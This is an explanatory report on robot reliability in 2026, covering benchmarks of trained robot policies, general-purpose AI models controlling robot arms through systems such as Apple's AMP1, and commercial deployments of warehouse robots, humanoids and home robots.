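In April 2026, Generalist AI announced GEN-1, a robot model whose general training used recordings from pincers that people wear while they work. Ars Technica's *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability* (2026) quotes the company's claim that the model "crosses into production-level success rates" on a broad range of physical skills. Generalist also says GEN-1 can improvise new movements in response to disruptions.

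A 99 percent success rate is hard to establish. A robot that fails one time in a hundred has a 90 percent chance of succeeding ten times in a row, and a robot that fails one time in ten still has a 35 percent chance, so ten perfect runs do little to distinguish the two. To be 95 percent confident that a robot fails less than 1 percent of the time, a tester needs 299 successes in a row, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05. If the robot fails once, the tester needs even more runs.

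The results of those runs also hold only under the test conditions. A robot might fold the same cardboard box 299 times on one bench and then fail with a damp one. If GEN-1 kept its success rate in customers' buildings, it would exceed the 90 percent that Rivière and Denain suggest for folding laundry at home and come close to the 99 percent they want for picking goods in a warehouse. Their estimates also depend on speed and cost.

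The gap between Generalist's 99 percent and Physical Intelligence's 52 percent is weak evidence of which company has the better model, because Holson chose Physical Intelligence's tasks and the company spent little time on each, while Generalist chose which skills to announce. Still, the two figures suggest that methods that succeed with a sock half the time can become much more reliable on a job that a company works on seriously.

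### When the camera, the table or the objects change

A policy trained on recorded demonstrations may learn patterns that hold only in the room where the recordings were made. If the camera was always in one spot behind the robot, a cup in the lower left of the picture was always in the same place on the table. After someone moves the camera, a cup in the lower left is in a different place, and the arm may reach to the wrong spot.

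Liao and colleagues studied such changes with real robots. In 2,331 trials of three tasks, they varied the object's position on a grid of 121 squares, set the table at one of three heights an inch apart, and put the camera in one of three places. They scored partial success instead of recording only pass or fail. Their main aim was to make testing more efficient. Software chose the most informative set-up for each new trial, which required 20 to 40 percent fewer trials than choosing at random. They also cite earlier benchmarks in which general robot policies were more sensitive to camera position and to the starting arrangement of robot and objects than to lighting or background.

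Simulators can test many more changes. The robot company X Square Robot built 44 simulated tasks for its *X2Real Technical Report* (2026) and fine-tuned four general policies on demonstrations, using 300 for each tabletop task. The best policy succeeded 53.9 percent of the time in conditions like those of its training and 34.3 percent in unfamiliar ones. The drop was particularly large on tasks that required memory, following complicated instructions, or fine handling. The company also ran a model on real robots and found a correlation of 0.84 between the simulated and real scores. That makes the simulated scores good for comparing policies, but a score of 34 percent does not mean that a real robot would succeed 34 percent of the time.

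Guru, Argus and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test, also in simulation, in *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense*. They tested five policies, without any training or practice, on tasks designed to require some common sense as well as movement. The scenes came from more than a thousand rooms.

| Simulated task | Best policy's success rate |
|---|---|
| Lift an object from among others | 18.0% |
| Lift an object that other things cover | 14.0% |
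| Lift an object out of a closed container such as a drawer | 0% |
| Pack objects into a container amid clutter | 12.1% |
| Pack objects that other things cover | 14.2% |
| Pick something up by the right part, such as a hot pan by its handle | 26.6% |
| Stack blocks with the larger ones at the bottom | 0.2% |
| Lift whichever of two mugs has a ball under it | 0.3% |

The simulated robot's hardware does not explain the low scores, because the researchers kept only scenes in which a conventional program, given full information about every object, could complete the task with the same arm and gripper.

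Much of the trouble lay in choosing the right object. When five or more other objects stood close to the target, success fell by over half compared with a target that had nothing near it, and most failures in these cluttered scenes came from going for the wrong object. The policies showed a similar weakness when picking up the pan. They could often grasp it but not by its handle, and success roughly doubled when the researchers accepted any grip. Telling the robot explicitly to use the handle made little difference.

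The policies failed at the mug task partly because they had no memory of what the camera showed a moment earlier. In this task, the robot sees a ball before two mugs drop and hide it, then has to lift the correct mug. To add memory, the researchers had Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, a model that reasons about images, point to the correct mug, and a separate policy pick it up. This succeeded 28.2 percent of the time, compared with 17.3 percent when the same policy lifted a mug at random. Perfect choices would have doubled the random score to about 35 percent, so most of the remaining failures happened while grasping the mug.

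Guru and colleagues compared simulated results for one task, lifting an object amid clutter, with 295 attempts by real robots. The simulated and real success rates had a correlation of 0.79, and the five policies ranked in the same order in both. They made no such comparison for the other seven tasks.

The researchers suspect that the training data caused most of the failures. Three of the policies differ in design but succeeded and failed in the same scenes far more often than chance would predict. All three succeeded together in 38 scenes out of 1,000, compared with the 5.5 expected if their results had been independent. All five policies had been fine-tuned on DROID, a collection of robot recordings. In a sample of 396 of those recordings, only about 17 percent had four or more objects close to the target, and the instructions almost never mentioned a hidden object or a particular place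 to grip. This is good circumstantial evidence, but nobody has yet trained the same policies on cluttered scenes to see whether the failures go away. If the suspicion is right, the low scores reflect a gap in the training data that more recordings can fill.

Training robots to cope with new conditions could take a lot of recording. Holson told Scientific American that Physical Intelligence's robots might fail with a different table, different lighting or a different sock, and that each step towards general use seems to take about ten times as much data. At that rate, nine hours of recordings for one sock in one room would become 90 hours for a range of socks, and 900 for a range of socks in a range of rooms. A general model could use much of the same data for many tasks, as Toyota's trials suggest it does.

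### Fingers and touch

Nearly all of these robots have simple two-finger grippers. Multi-fingered hands have been available for many years, but they are hard to demonstrate with. In 2008, Holson worked on a robot that had one hand with 22 independent movements and one large two-finger gripper. When he operated the robot by remote control, he used the gripper for most jobs. An operator with a headset can easily open and close a gripper, but has trouble seeing and controlling each finger of a hand separately. A policy trained on such demonstrations inherits this problem.

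The Korean company RLWRLD built its RLDX-1 model for hands of this kind and announced it in May 2026. The model takes in touch and joint force as well as images. According to *RLDX-1 beats Pi 0.5 and Groot 1.6 on SOTA dexterity benchmarks*, in the newsletter Robots & Startups, the best available VLAs consistently failed when the company tested them on pouring, turning an object within the hand, and grasping in response to movement. RLWRLD blames the lack of touch and force signals, much as Brooks does.

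RLWRLD's model beat NVIDIA's GR00T on several benchmarks. LIBERO, SIMPLER and RoboCasa are simulations, and the newsletter regards the first two as out of date. RLWRLD designed another, DexBench, itself, with 18 tasks and 55 test cases. Because the company sells a model with a sense of touch, it has good reason to design tasks that need one, so its DexBench results are weaker evidence than a win on another group's tasks. Vincent Duchaine of Robotiq, a company that makes grippers, expects touch to matter because robots that rely on cameras reach the right position but then struggle with insertion and assembly, where the useful information is in the forces.

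Physical Intelligence's robot inserted a key, so Duchaine's claim is too strong as a general rule. But the tasks that the company's robots left undone involve the hand more than the arm. In his second post, Holson still listed the orange, the dress shirt, the self-closing push door, and the key that the robot must turn within the hand that receives it.

GMT8 Press' *The Star Moving Era won the first place in the Benjie's Olympics* (2026) reported on 10 April that the Chinese company Xingdong Era's robot had peeled an orange by hand, without tools, 35 percent faster than Physical Intelligence's robot had done it with a tool. The company also beat its rival's time by 25 percent on the key task and 30 percent on the sock task, and used about a third less training data for the sock. Machine Heart's *How a Chinese Company Swept the Embodied Intelligence Olympics* describes the robot as fully autonomous.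 Both are brief trade reports of a company's success, and a record time comes from a single good run. Still, one good run is enough to show that a robot can peel an orange by hand, a task that Holson had called "super tricky" about seven months earlier.

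## Trials in which general-purpose AI models control robots

Policies that learn from demonstrations often go for the wrong object when a table is cluttered. General-purpose AI models are much better at working out which object a person means, so in 2026 several teams tested whether such a model could control a robot without being trained to do so. Some set-ups failed every time and others succeeded almost every time. Much of the difference came from how the model sent its commands.

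### From joint forces to supervising a trained policy

In *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, July 2026), a team at Anthropic gave twelve models from five companies control of simulated robots, including a four-legged machine, a humanoid and a robot arm. The team compared four ways of controlling the robots.

| Method | What the model does | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Direct control | chooses each joint force or small movement in turn | the best model finished 5.5 percent of the arm's tasks, and many finished none |
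| Programming | writes a Python program that controls the joints | the best programs kept the four-legged robot balanced for nearly two seconds |
| Training | designs the rewards and trains a new policy | newer models trained better policies, but none could stand the humanoid up |
| Supervision | accepts, changes or replaces the movements that a trained policy proposes | far better than direct control of the arm, but worse than leaving the policy alone |

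In the arm tests, the model had to do kitchen jobs such as putting a plate on the stove. It chose one small movement of the gripper, received new camera images and force readings, and then chose the next movement. Each model made 200 attempts, so a success rate of 5.5 percent means 11 successes. Newer models reached and gripped the right object more often than older ones but still rarely finished the job. One difficulty was judging distance from a picture. When the researchers added a cursor that reported which object lay under a point and how far away it was, the success rate of the best model, Claude Mythos Preview, rose from 6 to 32 percent on ten of the tasks.

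No model stood the humanoid up from a collapsed position. The researchers paused the simulation while the model chose its next command, so slow replies did not cause the failures. The humanoid has 29 joints, and a small error can tip it over unless the controller corrects it immediately. Trained policies already make humanoids stand and walk, so the failures reflect a limit of those models rather than of machines in general.

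Slow replies would also matter on a real robot. Balancing takes about 83 commands a second. A model that answers without extended reasoning produces 0.2 to 0.4 a second, which is 200 to 400 times too slow, so a robot that started to tip would fall before the first correction arrived.

A model can avoid this problem if a trained policy handles the fast movements. Berman and colleagues paired each model with such a policy, a VLA called MolmoAct. On familiar tasks, every pair did worse than MolmoAct alone, partly because the models overrode good movements. On three new tasks that MolmoAct always failed, Mythos Preview succeeded in a significant share of attempts. A supervising model therefore helps most when the policy can't do the task alone, but it has to recognise when that is the case.

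### How Apple's agent works

In November 2026, a team at Apple reported much higher success rates with another way of giving commands. Bagherieh, Appiah Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *On Agentic Manipulation Policies*, built AMP1, software that connects a general-purpose model to a robot. The model works in a loop:

1. It requests camera images and a list of the objects on the table.
2. It reasons about what to do next.
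3. It writes and runs Python code that sets out a series of gripper positions and the time at which the gripper should reach each one.
4. The software checks that the arm can reach those positions at a safe speed, then moves it.
5. The model looks again, and continues, corrects a mistake or stops.

One reply can therefore command a whole sweep of the arm, whereas a model in Anthropic's arm tests chose a single small step per reply. AMP1 also supplies distance measurements, camera positions and a rough 3D model of each object. It has no routines for grasping, pushing or placing, and it does not choose where to grip, so the AI model has to work these out and write new code each time.

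In one simulated run, the model had to put a banana in a bowl. It reasoned that the centre of a curved object may lie outside the object, so it aimed for the point on the banana nearest its centre. A preview showed that the fingers would hit the table, so the model raised the grip slightly. After the lift, a sensor showed that the fingers had closed further, and the model inferred that the banana had slipped or turned. It estimated that the banana now hung about 7 centimetres below the gripper, checked that the banana would clear the rim, and released it into the bowl. The run took eight turns of the loop.

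### Success rates in simulation and on real robots

RoboLab-120 is a set of 120 simulated tabletop tasks given to a robot as written instructions. With Google's Gemini 4 Argon in control, AMP1 succeeded in 85.6 percent of 1,200 zero-shot attempts. The best vision-language-action model on the public leaderboard scored 49.2 percent. The best world-action model, which predicts both how the scene will change and how the robot should move, scored 42.9 percent. When the instructions were vaguer, AMP1's score fell only to 84.0 percent, while the world-action model's fell to 28.4 percent.

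Bagherieh and colleagues examined AMP1's 173 failures and traced 121 of them to the benchmark. The robot could not grip some objects normally, such as a pomegranate wider than its gripper could open, and the automatic checker sometimes rejected correct results. The researchers examined failures only for their own system, but the rival policies faced the same objects and checker, so those policies' scores are probably too low as well.

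The real trials covered twelve tasks, with nine attempts each, on three copies of the same robot arm. Claude Opus 5.5 controlled the arm and succeeded in 104 of 108 attempts. FLUX 3 Action, the world-action model, succeeded in 49, and Physical Intelligence's π0.5 in 30.

| Task (nine attempts each) | π0.5 | FLUX 3 Action | AMP1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put the cube and the banana in the bowl | 9 | 9 | 9 |
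| Pour the blue cubes onto the plate | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| Put all the tools except the hammer in the right bin | 3 | 2 | 9 |
| Put all the lemons and the orange on the plate | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Cover each cube with a cup, then uncover the yellow cube | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Push four cubes into a straight row with a spatula | 0 | 0 | 9 |

The trained policies did as well as AMP1 when the instruction was simple. They fell behind when they had to leave something out, remember what was under a cup or use a tool. The Apple team chose the tasks, and several depend more on understanding than on dexterity, which suits a general-purpose model.

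The comparison also favours AMP1 because it could clear the error and carry on if the arm hit something and stopped, whereas the same event ended a trained policy's attempt. Without that option AMP1 succeeded 94 times, which is the fairer figure to compare with 49 and 30. With 104 successes in 108 attempts, AMP1's true success rate on these tasks could plausibly be anywhere from 91 to 99 percent.

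### Strategies that nobody programmed

When the model could not grip an object directly, it sometimes found another way. It pushed a flat book until one edge stuck out over the side of the table, then gripped that edge. In another trial, it had to put a bowl on a plate, but the bowl lay upside down on a bin and was too wide to grip. The model slid the plate against the bin and pushed the bowl off the edge so that it landed on the plate. When asked for a yellow block that no camera could see, the model reasoned that an upturned mug was large enough to hide one, and moved the mug.

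It could also learn from a failed movement. When the arm stopped short of a shelf for no visible reason, the model inferred that another shelf lay just outside the camera's view and approached from a different angle. In a task that required sorting metal brackets by weight, it compared them on a balance scale.

These are selected examples, and such improvisation is rare. In 1,200 simulated attempts, Opus 5.5 pushed an object in 4 percent and dragged one in 1 percent. It far more often took routine steps, such as measuring a container before putting something in it (66 percent). The examples are still evidence against the idea that a robot can only repeat movements from its training data.

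### The choice of model and written notes

With the AMP1 software unchanged, Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded in 82.8 percent of the RoboLab attempts, the smaller Haiku 5.5 in 51.6 percent and the older Opus 4.5 in 35.2 percent. Success rates across 13 models ranged from 12.8 to 85.6 percent. The better models also handled missing information better. Without distance measurements or camera positions, Opus 5.5 still succeeded in 75.8 percent of attempts, because it could work out the geometry by comparing pictures from several angles, while Haiku 5.5 fell to 10.7 percent.

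When the researchers added ready-made routines for grasping and placing, the weakest model's score rose by 17.6 points, but the four strongest models' scores fell by up to 7.5 points. A routine that automatically retries a failed grip reports only whether it eventually succeeded, so a strong model cannot see what went wrong and fix it.

The model can also improve with practice, without changes to its network. Bagherieh and colleagues gave Opus 5.5 a folder for notes and code and tested it on RoboDojo, a set of 42 simulated tasks for two-armed robots. Without notes, it succeeded 26.4 percent of the time. After up to 48 practice attempts at each task, it succeeded 84.1 percent of the time on arrangements it had not seen, compared with 68.9 percent for the best entry on the public leaderboard. In a task based on mahjong, for example, it compared a failed attempt with a successful one, found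 that the tile in the failed attempt was upside down, and wrote down which end was the top.

The 84.1 percent is somewhat inflated because the team ran the practice five times for each task and kept the best set of notes. In a harder test, the model had one attempt at each of the 42 tasks in turn and kept all its notes in one folder. This practice raised its success rate to 57.6 percent, including gains on tasks it had not yet tried. Some of its notes, such as those on the robot's reach and how to grip without distance measurements, apply to any task.

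### How much a faster model would help

AMP1's main weakness is speed. A successful real trial took 280 seconds on average, and the arm was moving for only 69 of them. The other 211 went on reasoning, running code and processing images. The trained policies took 44 seconds (FLUX 3 Action) and 62 seconds (π0.5). If reasoning time fell to a tenth, the calculation would be:

- now: 69 + 211 = 280 seconds
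- ten times faster: 69 + 21 = 90 seconds
- instant: 69 seconds

A model that replied ten times faster would save a little less than this, because some of the 211 seconds is not spent waiting for the model. The averages also cover only successful attempts, and the trained policies succeeded mostly on the easier tasks. The cube and banana tasks give a better comparison because all three systems succeeded every time. AMP1 took 182 seconds, 44 of them moving, while the trained policies took 26 and 30. If its reasoning took a tenth of the time, AMP1 would take 58 seconds, about twice as long as the trained policies.

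A person might need five seconds for the same job. Rivière and Denain suggested that a home robot could work five times slower than a person and still be worth having, which would allow 25 seconds. The trained policies come close to that. AMP1 would miss it even if it reasoned instantly, because its arm movements alone take 44 seconds, so besides reasoning faster it also has to move faster or waste fewer movements.

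Failures take time too. FLUX 3 Action failed 59 times for its 49 successes. If every failure had lasted the full five minutes allowed, the model would have used about 400 seconds of robot time per success, more than AMP1. Many failures probably ended sooner, but someone has to put the objects back afterward.

Bagherieh and colleagues expect the waiting to shrink, partly because the cost of a given level of AI ability has fallen about tenfold a year, though cheaper models are not always faster. In their own results, the robot consulted the model about half as often when it reused code from its notes, which reduces the waiting more directly. For a folding or tidying robot, the waiting looks like a reliability limit that engineering can reduce. For balancing, a model ten times faster would still be 20 to 40 times too slow, so a faster program would have to do that job.

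### Why 5.5 and 85.6 percent are not one trend

The scores of 5.5 and 85.6 percent for AI control of robot arms, from two studies four months apart, are not directly comparable because the studies used different models, tasks and ways of giving commands. Claude Opus 4.5 took part in both and scored below 5.5 percent under direct control in Anthropic's kitchens but 35.2 percent with AMP1, a difference that model progress cannot explain.

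The method of control can affect results even when the model and tasks stay the same. NVIDIA's Astranomy system prompts the model for one small step at a time and does not let it run code. With Opus 5.5, it succeeded in 25.3 percent of attempts on 30 RoboLab tasks, while AMP1 scored 84.7 percent with the same model and tasks.

Progress in the models themselves can be measured by holding the software and tasks fixed, and two such comparisons show large gains. With AMP1, Opus 4.5 scored 35.2 percent and Opus 5.5 scored 82.8 percent. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026) reports that on RoboDojo, with the same controls, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded 0.88 percent of the time and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, 22.48 percent.

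### Tests of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) reports that an OpenAI employee soon had it paint a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge with a cheap robot arm, and that the result was very good after five rounds. Several research teams then ran proper trials. These trials finished before Apple's paper appeared, so they test the general approach and not AMP1 itself.

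The approach works well on simple tabletop tasks. In *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026), a team at the robotics company Galbot reports that Astra succeeded in 49 of 50 attempts at ten RoboLab tasks, compared with 18 for π0.5. Astra also does well when a robot has to remember what it saw, which the VLAs asked to find a ball under a mug failed to do. *Can a Frontier VLM Serve as a Robot Policy for Memory-Dependent Manipulation?* (2026) reports that Astra succeeded in 92.1 percent of 800 simulated attempts at 16 memory tasks, compared with 60.8 percent for the best trained entry on the leaderboard. People scored 90.5 percent, though with easier controls that supplied ready-made skills.

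Success is less consistent when the handling is harder. *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (Zhou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tested Astra on five tasks with a real two-armed robot. It succeeded in 10 of 25 attempts without a demonstration, and in 20 of 25 after seeing one demonstration of a similar task. It succeeded every time at putting a block on a plate. Without a demonstration, it failed all five attempts to pick up a mango that was too long for the gripper and lay beside a peach, because it either did not turn the gripper across the fruit or hit the peach. After one demonstration, it succeeded three times out of five. In the shelf task, it knocked the whole shelf over. Five attempts per task is a small sample, but these results show that AMP1's 96 percent on its twelve tasks would not carry over to every tabletop task.

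Zhou and colleagues also built a simulated test in which the tasks used everyday objects and had obvious goals but required awkward movements, such as turning a long bar to fit through a narrow opening. Astra succeeded in 4 of 36 attempts. It often chose a first movement that made the next one impossible. Astra had the same problem in an older simulated benchmark, where it opened a drawer that then blocked its way to the bowl it was supposed to put inside.

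### Fingers, touch and force

AMP1's real-world trials used one kind of arm with a two-finger gripper, on objects that mostly stayed where they were. The model cannot adjust a movement once it has started, so it would react too late to catch a slipping plate. None of the tasks involved threading a needle, tightening a stiff bolt or kneading dough. The results therefore provide little evidence about the finer or more forceful parts of a surgeon's or a plumber's work.

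Tests of Astra with robot hands give a better idea of that gap. In simulation, the Galbot team asked it to keep turning a cylinder in a multi-fingered hand. Astra kept the cylinder within the target angle 0.5 percent of the time, while a policy trained for that task managed 77 percent. Astra usually kept hold of objects but could not let go with some fingers and reposition those fingers while the others held on. On ten broader tasks with robot hands, Astra alone scored 16.6 out of 100, a trained version of π0.5 scored 44.2, and the two together scored 61.6. In the combined system, π0.5 supplied 88 percent of the movements, and Astra stepped in mainly after errors such as a missed grip. Supervision helped more here than in Anthropic's tests on familiar tasks, though the models, robots and tasks all differed.

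Touch also helped. Zhou and colleagues tested Astra on five simulated tasks that depend on contact, such as plugging in a cable. It succeeded in 14 percent of attempts with cameras alone and 50 percent when the software also sent it the forces on the fingers as numbers. This supports Rodney Brooks's view that cameras miss something important. It also suggests that a model can use touch readings without a huge collection of touch recordings, at least for correcting a blocked plug.

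### What becomes of the data shortage

Ken Goldberg's estimate of a 100,000-year data gap assumes that a capable general-purpose robot needs about as much robot data as a language model needs text. AMP1 used no demonstrations or training on robots, and it beat policies that had both. For picking things up and putting them down, a model seems able to get most of what it needs from text, images and code. Developers do not publish all their training data, so some of it may show robots, but it was not the recorded practice at a particular job that VLAs rely on.

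The shortage of training data still matters for controlling robot fingers. The version of π0.5 that beat Astra with robot hands had trained on 100 demonstrations of each task. That is very little data by Goldberg's standards, but it taught the model something that Astra's general knowledge did not provide. The data argument now applies most clearly to skills that nobody can work out from a picture and some geometry, such as shifting a grip without dropping the object.

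General-purpose models could also help to fill the gap. An arm that completes a task every 280 seconds would finish about 300 in a day, producing nearly six hours of recorded movement without a human operator. Bagherieh and colleagues suggest using such recordings to train smaller, faster policies. These would combine the general model's understanding with a trained policy's speed, but they would learn only skills that the general model already has.

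## Robots in factories, warehouses and homes

A robot arm that succeeds in 96 percent of its laboratory trials may still be useless in a warehouse, where it has to work whole shifts and someone has to clear up after each failure. Rivière and Denain assessed for Epoch AI how much progress robots had made on real jobs by February 2026. They judged each job by the machine that did it best, whether that was an arm, a humanoid, a drone or a wheeled robot.

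### Where each task stood in February 2026

Rivière and Denain placed 14 tasks on their five-step scale. At the early research stage, robots have done only fragments of a task. At the next stage, "significant limits in lab", they have the individual skills but only under severe constraints. Once a task is validated in the laboratory, they show most of the skills with reasonable reliability in controlled conditions. In a pilot, they do real work in a limited area or role. In production, they are worth their cost and meet the field's standards.

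| Stage | Handling objects | Getting around |
|---|---|---|
| Early research | cooking simple meals; assembling IKEA furniture | |
| Significant limits in the laboratory | connecting cables inside a PC; inserting small objects such as keys; watering plants; cleaning a kitchen; taking out the rubbish | |
| Validated in the laboratory | sorting parcels on a conveyor; folding basic laundry; tidying a bedroom | |
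| Pilot | | carrying a person through a building; delivering food |
| Production | picking and placing goods of varying weight and fragility | inspecting pipes and cables underwater |

Robots had performed all three navigation tasks outside the laboratory, but only one of the eleven handling tasks. Small errors in position matter far less in moving around than in grasping.

The ratings depend partly on how strictly Rivière and Denain defined each task. The cooking robot must learn a new recipe from fewer than ten demonstrations, and the furniture-building robot must assemble a model it has not trained on. The laundry task is less strict, since the robot may take ten times as long as a person and need not undo any buttons.

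### Why picking works and cooking does not

A warehouse pick is one grasp and one release. The company can arrange the building to suit the robot, and if the robot can't lift an item, it leaves it for a person.

Cooking and furniture assembly require many different actions in sequence. The closest thing to a furniture robot that Rivière and Denain found was a Berkeley machine that holds planks in position while a person drives the screws. The last plank has special handles for the machine's gripper. Zippy, a pair of robot arms, cooks meat for professional chefs, but people peel and cut the ingredients first. Apart from specialised appliances, no robot had made pasta or a salad. Some cooking mistakes, such as overcooking pasta, also cannot be undone.

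A robot that gets each step of a six-step job right 90 percent of the time finishes only about half its jobs, and longer jobs require much higher reliability at each step. Both this figure and the table assume that every step is equally reliable and that one mistake ruins the job.

| Success per step | Finishes a 10-step job | Finishes a 20-step job | Failures in 1,000 separate picks |
|---|---|---|---|
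| 95% | 60% | 36% | 50 |
| 99% | 90% | 82% | 10 |
| 99.9% | 99% | 98% | 1 |

The last column gives the failures per hour for a group of robots that makes 1,000 picks an hour. If a worker needs a minute to fix each failure, robots with a 95 percent success rate take up 50 minutes of every hour, which is nearly a full-time job. At 99 percent they take up ten minutes, and at 99.9 percent one minute. Rivière and Denain's threshold of 99 percent for picking is therefore about where the robots start to save labour.

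A robot cook that gets 95 percent of its steps right would ruin almost two out of three 20-step meals. If it noticed and repaired half of its errors, it would in effect get 97.5 percent of the steps right and finish 60 percent of the meals instead of 36.

### Robots that already earn money

Amazon's Vulcan is a pair of fixed robot systems that put goods into fabric storage pods and take them out. Amazon compares the stowing tool to a ruler stuck onto a hair straightener. The ruler pushes aside whatever is already in the compartment, and two paddles hold the new item and run it in on small conveyor belts. Force sensors keep the pressure low enough to avoid damage. Another arm picks items, using a camera to choose a spot on the item and a suction cup to hold it.

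In 2025 Amazon's Vulcan robot could handle 75 percent of the million kinds of item at a warehouse in Spokane, Washington, and work 20 hours a day, according to Barchart. Fortune (2025) reported a trial in Hamburg and plans for more sites in the United States and Germany in 2026. According to the automation company Vention, Amazon expects the robots to handle more than 80 percent of stowed items at 300 an hour, which would come to 6,000 items per robot in a 20-hour day.

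These numbers come from Amazon, and outsiders can't check them the way they could for a product on open sale. BTW Media points out that Amazon's warehouse robots mainly serve Amazon, and that the company publishes no price or service agreement for them. Rivière and Denain say Vulcan is close to a person's speed on each operation, but that it works in a zone without people, barely moves from its spot, and calls for help with items it can't handle.

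Stretch, a wheeled robot from Boston Dynamics that unloads heavy boxes from containers, has paying customers, including Gap. Rivière and Denain estimate that it costs $300,000 to $500,000. They say it seems to work faster than people, though an employee has to bring it to the right container. Roboticists they interviewed put reliability in this kind of warehouse work above 99 percent, and possibly at 99.9 percent. These figures are informed opinion, not measurements, but a logistics company would be unlikely to keep such an expensive machine if it dropped one box in twenty. Boston Dynamics says its customers have more than 2,000 of its robots, though that total includes Spot, its four-legged inspection robot.

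The best numbers for sustained work with soft objects come from DYNA Robotics. Its robot folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours without human help and succeeded 99.4 percent of the time, which means about five failures. With a sample of this size, the true success rate for that set-up is likely between roughly 98.6 and 99.8 percent. The robot took about 100 seconds per napkin, which DYNA described as 60 percent of human speed. That implies a person would need a minute per napkin, so either the fold must be elaborate or DYNA must have understated human speed.

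DYNA also used robots at a commercial laundry, where they folded more than 200,000 towels for ten clients in three months, and 99 percent passed the quality check. A family's laundry is more varied than towels and napkins. Physical Intelligence reported 95 percent success on T-shirts and shorts but 75 percent on harder items such as jeans.

### Humanoids at work

Humanoid robots do far less work than Vulcan, although they get far more attention. Alex Zhou, the founder of the robot-hand maker LinkerBot, estimated that about 20,000 were installed worldwide in 2025 but that only a few thousand were working, with most of the rest bought for entertainment. Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026) cites the estimate in an analysis of Agility Robotics, which makes a two-legged robot called Digit. Agility, which listed on the Nasdaq in November 2026, had revenue of $174,362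 in the first half of 2026.

Agility's best-documented customer is the logistics company GXO. MoveTheNeedle.news' *Agility joins Nasdaq as Digit humanoid robots expand* (2026) describes Digit lifting plastic crates from mobile robots onto conveyors at GXO's warehouse in Flowery Branch, Georgia. GXO says Digit has moved more than 100,000 crates there. The companies signed their commercial agreement in June 2024, so if the count runs to late October 2026, the average is about 120 crates a day, which a person lifting two a minute could move in an hour. The real average may be higher, since Digit may have passed 100,000 some time ago.

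Agility also reports 65,000 operating hours across all its sites and about 98 percent accuracy "while on-task" at GXO. According to Nexithon Technologies, no company publishes how many crates a robot moves per hour, how many hours each robot works, or how often a person has to step in. A customer needs those numbers to work out whether the robot pays for itself.

Agility's largest order covers 1,000 robots of a new model for three years at just over $300 million, or about $100,000 per robot per year. At that price, a robot would cost $50 an hour if it worked one shift, around 2,000 hours a year, and about $14 an hour if it worked 20 hours a day for 350 days a year. The order depends on Agility meeting milestones, the buyer has ties to the company, and Agility had built only about ten robots of this model.

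GXO's chief executive, Patrick Kelleher, says the company has not yet made a return on its humanoids and expects one in a couple of years. In November 2026 it nevertheless signed a letter of intent for up to 1,000 Apollo humanoids over four years from another maker, Apptronik. The rollout is subject to successful trials, according to Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026). The Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒 reports in *物流巨頭GXO擴大自動化 擬引進千台人形機器人* (2026) that Apollo has reached 96 percent of the human benchmark in tests such as gathering goods into sets. The first robots are due in late 2027, if they meet agreed targets for productivity and safety.

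China is building more humanoids than the United States, and some of their factory results look strong. PIABOT's G2 robot completed 2,283 tasks in an eight-hour trial without an error, and cut the time for making a seat-belt part from 18 seconds to 12.9. That many successes in a row gives 95 percent confidence that the failure rate under those conditions was below 0.13 percent. The battery maker CATL claims 99 percent reliability at human speed for humanoids that plug connectors into battery packs, a hard task because the attached cables twist and sag. In both cases, the robot repeats one job at one kind of workstation.

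Atlas, the humanoid from Boston Dynamics, sorted roof racks on its own in an October 2025 test at a Hyundai factory in Georgia. Hyundai is Atlas's first customer but also owns 88 percent of Boston Dynamics, according to The Decoder, so its purchase is weaker evidence of demand than Gap's use of Stretch.

### Home robots and their remote operators

1X sells NEO, a soft-covered humanoid for the home, for $20,000 or $499 a month. In July, Mielnik's *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód* (2026) reported that the first robots were due in American homes at the end of 2026 and that human operators would steer them at first, which raised doubts about privacy. In October, *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026), in the Russian magazine Компьютерра, still described a robot controlled by an operator in a virtual reality headset.

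A remote operator can make a home robot useful before it can work alone, and recordings of the operator's work can train it. But the customer is buying a person's labour and letting a stranger see into the house. When an operator completes a task, that is evidence that the robot's motors and joints can do it, but not that its software can.

Videos make this hard to judge. Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026) looked at ten widely watched videos from robot makers. Three, all from Figure, were labelled autonomous, one was partly labelled, five had no label, and one was not checked. None of the makers disclosed when a person was controlling the robot.

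Loki Robotics is more open about its use of remote control. Rivière and Denain cite the company's claims that its cleaning robots had worked eight-hour shifts on campuses and in offices for over six months, and that many unusual situations needed remote control. One of its robots can take rubbish out of a building by lift, about ten times slower than a person, but it has only one arm and can't tie the bag.

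Stanford's AI Index found that robots still fail at roughly 88 percent of household tasks, according to *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, 2026). The average depends on which chores are included, and a robot could still be good at one of them, such as folding T-shirts. But the 88 percent figure fits Epoch AI's ratings, in which no household task had got beyond the laboratory.

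### Stairs, falls and batteries

Developers of Atlas and Digit admitted in 2026 that their robots could not reliably manage an arbitrary staircase or door, though they can probably get a robot up a particular staircase. In *Backflips are easy, stairs are hard* (Gordon, 2025), Deepak Pathak, who runs the robotics company Skild AI, explains that a robot skipping along a pavement interacts only with the ground, while one climbing stairs or picking up a bottle has to keep correcting its movements by what it sees.

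A door also pushes back on the robot opening it. The common remedy is to move slowly, which Pulkit Agrawal of MIT, speaking to Quanta Magazine, compared to shifting a chair with a car. Scott Kuindersma, formerly of Boston Dynamics, thinks a useful humanoid has to control force as well as position.

Even a very good climber would fall too often for a home. Suppose a humanoid gets 99.9 percent of stair steps right:

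- One flight of 15 steps: 0.999¹⁵ = 0.985, so it falls about once in 67 flights
- Ten flights a day: a fall nearly every week
- One fall in ten years: 36,500 flights × 15 steps, or about one mistake in 550,000 steps

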